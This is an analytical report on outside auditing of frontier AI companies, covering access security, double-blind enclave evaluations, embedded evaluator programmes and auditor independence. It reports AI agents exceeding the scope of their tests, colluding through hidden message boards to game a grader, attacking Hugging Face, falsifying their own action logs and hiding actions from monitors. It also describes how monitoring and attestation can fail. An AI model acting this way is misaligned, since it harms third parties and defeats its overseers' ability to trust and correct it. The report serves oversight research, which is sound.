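The row for reading internals combines access to weights with access to activations, though the two carry very different risks. The high rating for theft is appropriate for the weights. A record of the activations on a few thousand prompts may reveal something about the design, but it is not a working model. A developer therefore can't fairly cite this rating as a reason to refuse access to activations alone.

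The ratings also measure how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and take many of their examples from fields other than auditing. In the closest real case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a good reason not to hand out weights, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk from auditors who use a model on the company's own machines.

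### Working on the company's machines

The simplest protection is to require auditors to use the developer's computers in its building. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI-issued devices that "never left the premises".

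This arrangement makes it hard to copy files, but an auditor can still remember what they read. They could tell a rival in one sentence that a certain training method works, and the rival might pay well to know. Reuters reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to competitors. A supervised reading room without phones or network access limits how much an auditor can carry away, but they can still remember what they read there, so the company has to rely on vetting and confidentiality agreements.

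Company devices also let the company record every search the auditor runs and every file the auditor opens. If an auditor suspects that staff ignored a warning, those staff might learn of the suspicion before the auditor questions them. An escort creates a similar problem, since employees may be less frank when a colleague is listening.

OpenAI's protocols of November 2026 set the security terms separately for each assessor. Each engagement starts with an agreed scope and the "access, resources, and safety arrangements" it needs, according to the announcement quoted by thezvi. Depending on the assessment, outside assessors can use checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Several of these have high ratings in the matrix, so OpenAI evidently believes it can manage the risk of letting selected outsiders use them.

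### Looking inside the model without taking it away

An auditor who wants to study activations doesn't need the weights file. The developer can build an interface that runs the model on the auditor's prompts and returns the activations, or lets the auditor alter them and watch how the model's behaviour changes. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed such a system, which runs on a secure-computing product from the company Tinfoil. According to Tinfoil (2026), the weights never leave the protected environment, and the system restricts and monitors what the auditor exports.

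The developer can also limit how fast data leaves the machines evaluators use. MINT Research, which publishes summaries of work on AI oversight, describes a proposal from Apollo Research to do this for evaluators who need large amounts of raw chain of thought. They would work on machines the developer controls. At a limit of 100 megabytes a day, copying out a 122-gigabyte model would take more than three years.

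A limit that tight would also stop the auditor from taking raw activations off site. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers for every token, at two bytes per number. The activations for a single 1,000-token transcript would take up about 1.3 gigabytes, so those for fewer than 100 transcripts would match the size of the 122-gigabyte model.

The auditor would have to analyse the activations on the company's machines and take away only the results. This needn't weaken the audit much. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, logistic regression on activations detected lies about as well as larger probes did. A logistic regression detector for one layer of this model would need about 8,000 numbers, or 16 kilobytes.

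### Hiding the auditor's questions

With all of these methods, the developer can still see the auditor's prompts and could train the model on them. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare this to a student reading the exam paper in advance. Some prompts are also sensitive, such as those a government uses to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

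Confidential computing can hide the model's weights from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer at the same time. It relies on an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to read. Before sending in anything secret, a user asks for an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software running inside, and checks that it matches the software they agreed to.

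Google DeepMind tried this in August 2026 with MLCommons, a group that maintains AI benchmarks, and AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage heads. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a technical report by Andrew Trask of the nonprofit OpenMined and 29 co-authors, describes the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was tested on questions from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The questions covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons.

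Each side first submitted its software for the other to approve. The enclave then received the weights and the encrypted questions, ran the model, and returned answers that only AVERI could decrypt. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the answers. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

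The software itself can contain trade secrets, so each side may want to hide parts of it. But hidden code might copy the questions and send them to Google. The report's solution is to break the software into very small pieces and let the hidden ones use only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can reach the network, so AVERI could approve code it wasn't allowed to read.

The pilot didn't fully achieve this. MINT Research explains that rebuilding the model entirely from publicly available components was too much work, so some of Google's own code stayed in place and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation, so AVERI had to trust Google for part of the proof that Google couldn't cheat.

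Isaac and colleagues describe the model as "frontier class", but it was a fast, cheap model that Google had released more than a year earlier, and it fitted on a single chip. The largest models need many chips, and the project's next goal is to make enclaves work across a cluster. The evaluators also saw only the model's answers, so this was a secure form of black-box access. Even so, it was an advance on OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, an earlier trial with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute that used an open model as a stand-in. The technical report puts the extra computing cost below 5%, based on measurements by the chip maker Nvidia, and says most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review.

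Enclaves can fail if their designers leave something out of the fingerprint. The security firm Trail of Bits examined one that WhatsApp uses to process private messages with AI and found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one case, the system loaded extra settings after taking its fingerprint, and a malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run their own code while the attestation still looked normal.

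An attestation also can't show that the questions were good, and it doesn't automatically show that the developer loaded the model it sells. The developer could put a safer version in the enclave instead. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes a system that would make this substitution harder by letting users verify that they are dealing with a compliant model.

### When the model gets out of the test

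None of these protections is designed for a model that attacks the outside world during a test. Evaluators often test a model with its filters off, and some give it internet access so it can work as a real attacker would. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how evaluations by two outside testers went wrong in late July 2026.

The AI Security Institute built simulated networks for models to break into. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. The institute found 19 cases in which a model went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

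GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, and opened accounts with outside internet services. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The server didn't work as intended, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

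The other tester was Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for OpenAI. It told the models they had no internet access, but they did because it had set up the environment incorrectly. The name of a fictional target was also the address of a real website. A model broke into the site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found there. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular was still investigating but had found no effects beyond the site's own data. The same environment had also led to incidents with other developers' models.

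Anthropic had a similar problem. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Irregular's model could leave its test without defeating any security because the internet connection was already open. Fairly ordinary precautions would probably have prevented the incident. The tester could have checked before each run that the machine couldn't reach an outside address, and refused to start if it could. It could also have given fictional targets names ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that no real site can use them.

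The AI Security Institute's problem is harder to fix, because it had turned on the internet for a good reason. The institute could copy common tools onto the isolated network and let agents download them from there. But an agent that needs a tool nobody thought to copy will look less capable than it is, so failing the safer test is weaker evidence that an agent lacks a capability. A compromise is to let the agent request other tools and have them fetched by a person, or by a program that allows only tools on a strict list.

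In response, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing within weeks. The review would cover how to identify the riskiest evaluations, when to allow internet access or lowered safeguards, how to handle login details, and when to stop a test and whom to tell. OpenAI listed these as topics for new rules but did not set out the rules. Irregular paused its evaluations, added safeguards and began writing a guide to containing such tests.

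OpenAI also tightened security for its own research in August, adding stricter isolation, continuous monitoring and a system that inspects the tokens its models produce, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. The changes were justified because the attack on Hugging Face came from one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Dangerous tests need strict rules whether employees or outside testers run them, so these incidents are a poor argument for keeping outsiders away.

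### Which restrictions does security justify?

The evidence clearly supports keeping a model's weights on the company's machines. The LLaMA leak shows how easily a model can spread once outsiders have copies, and nobody can recall it afterwards. The restriction also limits an audit very little, because an auditor can run the same tests through the company's systems. The evidence is just as strong for isolating tests of dangerous abilities, even if isolation makes some of those tests less realistic.

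Requiring auditors to use company devices also seems reasonable. METR and Redwood worked under that rule with access to OpenAI's internal code and documents, and still found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. If a developer can protect its secrets this way for three weeks, it needs a reason other than secrecy to refuse the same access for three months.

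Security is a weak reason to deny an on-site auditor access to activations or fine-tuning, because the auditor can use both on the developer's hardware now, without waiting for secure enclaves to mature. An enclave is necessary when the auditor needs to hide the questions from the developer or doesn't trust the developer to run them honestly.

Whether to grant access to the company's computing infrastructure is harder to decide. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR said in October that independent experiments would ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". The matrix rates the risk of stolen logins and lingering access as high. But companies face the same risks with their own employees and manage them with hardware keys and limited permissions.

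Unlike employees, outside evaluators may work with a developer's competitors soon after an audit. This risk justifies careful vetting and a small team, but it doesn't follow that the team should see less of the evidence. Employees can also be a risk. Hurel and colleagues mention a former Google employee whom American prosecutors accused in 2025 of stealing AI trade secrets.

Under its terms for Apollo, OpenAI can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. Only one of the three grounds is about security. Protecting intellectual property is a legitimate commercial interest, but the company could usually do so by having the auditor read the documents they need on site. If a request is technically infeasible,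 the company should be able to say what is missing and whether another form of the data would do.

The restrictions on talking to staff are harder to defend. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Technical safeguards can't protect what employees know, but a confidentiality agreement already covers what assessors may repeat, so the rule adds little protection against leaks. OpenAI also learns who has approached the auditor, which could discourage someone with a serious concern. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

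Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. The company has a better argument for this restriction, because the messages probably include employees' private matters and secrets from unrelated projects. Still, it could let assessors search the channels of the teams they are auditing, on a company device that can't export anything, and require staff to record which messages they withhold and why.

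## What have outside evaluators done inside AI companies so far?

By late November 2026, outside evaluators had reported on three stints inside AI companies, one at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. None lasted more than three weeks. Longer arrangements had begun at Anthropic and were about to begin at OpenAI.

Both companies promised evaluators employee-like access in September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this access should let embedded evaluators watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. Employees can also look things up without asking permission each time, which matters in an audit because evaluators who have to request every document can only request those they know exist.

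### A survey of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a rogue deployment, and how well such a deployment would withstand the company's security and monitoring.

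METR concluded that small rogue deployments were plausible but highly robust ones were not. This conclusion was about the industry as a whole, and METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, so readers can't tell which had the best defences.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that deep access and broad analysis allowed METR to put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR also argues that, for misalignment, assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing one model at release. The attack on Hugging Face two months after the report supports this argument, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

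The report also drew on METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in March, which an Anthropic staff member had initiated. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report on the exercise and showed a redacted version to only some of its own staff (METR, 2026).

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and many began working together to fool the scoring system. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)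 reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were doing this.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, which made six days in all. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out to answer seven questions:

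- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack (the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol). OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore worked mostly from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought.

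For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was likely to miss agents that used the message board but did nothing to Hugging Face. The investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts and pointed out the gaps. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these.

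They then checked whether this larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although small parts of many transcripts were missing. During the third visit they also found that they had misread "PHASEONE" as a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised hundreds of others.

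Wijk and colleagues found that the agents collaborated extensively. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small trials, but they are a problem for auditors, who rely on such records. If an agent can alter its log, the absence of misconduct in the log is weaker evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

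Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they went to further trouble because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such grader, so the extra effort was unnecessary. Someone reading only the transcripts would not have known this.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, and their further intrusions into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had led to the behaviour, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a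 "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The outside investigation can neither support nor refute that allegation.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* discusses why the safeguards failed. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before OpenAI published it and did not check its claims.

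### More than three people can read

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. If they averaged just one million, at three-quarters of a word per token, the 1,300 transcripts would contain about 975 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 32 years to finish them, or about 11 years if the three investigators split the reading.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check properly. One agent left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident,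 or really hard to understand".

The analysis agents also tended to see events from the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis agent might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, since other agents had approved it.

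GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have detected any. Auditors could reduce this risk by using another company's model, if the developer allowed it. They could also mix in transcripts whose contents they already know and count how often the analysis agents describe them correctly.

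Mother Jones fairly calls the result "not exactly a complete study", and the investigators are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. But they say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI. The findings probably vary in reliability, because counting the agents that used the message board takes less judgment than explaining why they joined the attack.

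### Three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring

Another review was already under way at OpenAI when the investigators arrived. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Like the METR employee at Anthropic in March, they found several new vulnerabilities.

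OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes, according to CNA. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so their findings are weak evidence of how good it is now. Assessing the current system would require another visit.

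The reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI are still the best evidence that a very small team can do useful work on site. In each review, one or two people with three weeks found problems in systems that the company was relying on. The number of problems they missed is much harder to estimate. Two testers working separately could estimate it roughly from the overlap between their lists. If one found ten vulnerabilities and the other found eight, with four on both lists, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. Together they would have found 14, leaving six undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because both testers tend to find the easy ones.

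### Evaluators move in at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first partner under the September pledge six days after making the pledge. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is to evaluate and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

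Anthropic gave no team size or start date for Faculty and said that many details of embedded evaluation were still being worked out. Four weeks later, it described its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as early-stage, with more limited access. Faculty therefore does not yet have the access that Anthropic described when it announced the deal.

On 15 October, Anthropic said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the six do not share what they learn with the rest of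 METR, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Excluding architecture is the most questionable of these limits, because alignment evaluators have good reason to ask about it. A design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would weaken any monitor that reads the chain of thought. Anthropic is worried about leaks, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

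Anthropic is organising its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations, those in the middle receive more information, and those in the highest have employee-like access. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

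Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that the bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison work in whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is right that they can't cover the whole company, but they can still find serious problems in the parts they choose to examine, as one or two people did in the monitoring reviews. Their silence about the rest wouldn't mean they approve of it.

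It is too early to judge what the six have achieved. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications, *Updates*, included two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November. METR describes both as external reviews, and it presented nothing on the list as the embedded team's work.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It linked the agreements to the White House accord it signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge, as thezvi noted.

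Apollo is sending six people, the largest team whose size is public, to work at OpenAI for four months. They will test the four claims about subversion that Apollo had proposed as the basis for such assessments. The work has two stages, each ending in a report. The first covers what training rewarded, and the second covers evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI would detect subversive reasoning. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of its interventions in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged.

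METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and decide for itself what to look for. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. The two also have a preliminary agreement on a second, broader review of monitoring.

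Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, will spend six weeks from early December judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what its staff can use: a handful of models with raw chains of thought, including at least one internal-only model; selected evaluations; a large number of transcripts; and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

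Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will monitor training runs, help debug them and look for ways to improve alignment. Their assessments are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Thezvi writes that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". The work may well make the models safer, but helping a developer fix its models is different from checking its claims about them.

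### How close is this to employee-like access?

| Arrangement | Team and time | Main access | Contact with staff | Employee-like? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | One-month assessment window | Best internal model at each of four companies; non-public information | Staff supplied information | No; METR relied largely on what the companies provided |
| METR on Anthropic's monitoring | 1 person, 3 weeks | Part of the monitoring and security systems | Not stated | No; limited to part of one system |
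| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | 3 people, 6 days | About 1,300 transcripts; messages between agents | 9 researchers | No; had to request data |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | 2 people, 3 weeks | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | Partly, for one system |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Not stated | Still being worked out | Not stated | Promised, but more limited in October |
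| METR at Anthropic | 6 people, ongoing | Internal systems, much as for Anthropic's risk teams | Staff encouraged to share | Mostly, with three exclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records | Approved staff; others on request | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Samples from one training run | Not stated | No; free to set priorities within that run |
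| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks; team size not stated | A handful of models; selected evaluations; transcripts | Selected researchers | No, by its own account |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | "Deep access" to models and systems, not defined | Works for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear |

Only METR's team at Anthropic has anything close to what the two chief executives promised. OpenAI's critics focus on this gap. Thezvi adds that none of OpenAI's four pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main job in Amodei's proposal.

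Two former OpenAI safety employees have sharply criticized the company. Mikita Balesni writes that in his last week there he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", given what Altman had already promised, and says nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" and said the company now wants to drop it quietly.

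OpenAI had fired both men, so they are not neutral. But Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with the company, also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time", according to Boise State Public Radio. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing the company's safety claims.

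The reply is right that standards are lacking, and Anthropic has said much the same, but this doesn't explain the gap. A company can work out what employee-like access means without an industry standard, by looking at the access its employees have. Anthropic gave METR something close to such access within five weeks of making its pledge.

The promise to deepen access is more credible. OpenAI extended the Hugging Face investigation from two days to six and supplied a much fuller set of transcripts when the investigators pointed out the gaps. It also intends to have Transluce back for about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. That would bring Transluce closer to checking the company's conduct, although the details are not final.

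### What did being on site add?

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and found that it cheated a great deal, but METR could not have learned from those tests that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to cheat together. This became known only after an incident inside OpenAI, and outsiders could study it in detail because the company showed them the records. The monitoring reviews also depended on internal access, in their case to code that someone testing a public model remotely would not see.

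The evaluators may not have needed to be in the building. OpenAI could in principle have sent the transcripts to METR's offices, though it had commercial reasons not to. Conversations with staff seem to have mattered more than physical presence. The evaluators asked how their data had been selected, learned that the selection was narrow, and got a better one. They might have managed this by video call, but nobody has compared on-site and remote work.

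OpenAI also controlled part of what the evaluators examined, even when they had on-site access. It decided which dates the Hugging Face investigation covered, and it selects much of the material in the November pilots. Six days was too short for even a narrow question, judging by how much the findings changed between the first and third visits.

The November pilots concentrate on alignment and monitoring. None is set up to test whether a model can replicate itself or persuade people on a large scale. Apollo would have reason to report a model's attempt to copy its own weights, since that could count as subversion, but looking for past attempts doesn't measure a model's ability to replicate itself. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's evaluations detect manipulation, among other behaviours. This may show whether the company would notice a manipulative model, but not how many people such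 a model could influence.

The earlier work doesn't fully cover self-replication or persuasion either. METR's idea of a rogue deployment overlaps with self-replication, because agents running secretly on a company's machines could be copies that a model started, though an agent can also go rogue without copying its weights. METR's team at Anthropic has the broadest remit and could study either subject. But it can't see customer data, and records of how people use the model would be the most useful evidence inside the company about persuasion.

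## What keeps an auditor independent?

An auditor with excellent access can still write a misleading report if the company has too much power over the auditor. Five powers matter: choosing the auditor, paying the auditor, setting the questions, deciding which employees may speak to the auditor, and deciding what the auditor publishes. A company can influence the report without having all five. For example, if it can decline to invite an auditor back, the auditor has a reason to soften the report even if the company never censors anything.

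The table compares four arrangements as the companies and evaluators described them between September and November 2026.

| Power | Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the auditor | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Paying | Anthropic | METR | Not stated | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
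| Setting the questions | Still being worked out | METR | Agreed claims, models and periods | Agreed scope; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Speaking to the auditor | Not stated | Anthropic encourages all staff to share | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Selected researchers |
| Publishing | Still being worked out | METR, except for sensitive details | Apollo, but OpenAI may ask for redactions | Transluce, but with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

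### Who chooses, and who pays?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a threat to independence. OpenAI also has to approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable because they will see the company's secrets. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

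A developer may also want to buy the evaluator it has chosen. Thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's refusal is to its credit, but an evaluator hoping for such an offer would have a strong reason to please the developer.

Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic justified this by citing the "importance and urgency" of the work and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The two companies also announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation contract if Faculty writes a harsh report.

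METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It relies on donations, which CNBC (2026) put at $13.6 million in 2024 and which have grown quickly since. It accepted computing credits from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but no other payment.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who still question METR's independence. He points to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing payment doesn't answer this criticism, because people can go easy on friends and former colleagues without being paid to. A METR employee found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in March, which is some evidence in METR's favour. But nobody can tell from published findings what an evaluator chose to overlook. A second evaluator with different donors and friends would be a better check.

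Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem goes beyond who pays for a given audit. An auditor who publishes an unfavourable report also has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" For a nonprofit that charges nothing, the equivalent risk is losing access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

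### Who sets the questions?

OpenAI said in September that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. This is sensible because the company has to prepare the data and the auditor needs to know what to expect. But the company might agree only to questions whose answers are unlikely to make it look bad. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News. If a model attempted subversion a week before an agreed period, Apollo might never see the evidence.

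Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before have control over their methods, evaluation criteria and conclusions. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor, including very different amounts of time and access. Different terms are reasonable for different jobs, but they make it hard to tell whether an assessor asked for less or was offered less. Transluce's right to publish its requests and OpenAI's answers makes this easier to tell. If OpenAI granted 17 of Transluce's 20 requests and refused three that all concerned one internal model, readers would know to be suspicious about that model. For the same reason, an evaluator should keep asking for material it expects the company to refuse.

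### Who may speak to the auditor?

Employees can tell an auditor about decisions that nobody wrote down. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio. She thought only two of OpenAI's four assessors were really allowed to talk to employees.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cancelled a safety test because it was delaying a release. Apollo can report the cancellation if it finds it in the records. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. Thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and describe how this limits its conclusions.

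The rule has a good reason behind it, since employees can be wrong and a casual remark shouldn't become a published accusation. But auditors could guard against this as journalists do, by looking for a second source and giving the company time to reply. Under OpenAI's rule, undocumented decisions are the hardest to report, which rewards a company for keeping poor records. Apollo's right to report a refusal only partly solves this problem, because OpenAI might decline to confirm a claim in the same words whether it was a false rumour or a damaging fact.

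What employees may tell outsiders became a much more serious question in October, when news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI accused them of passing sensitive information to others, including an outside review group, without following proper procedures.

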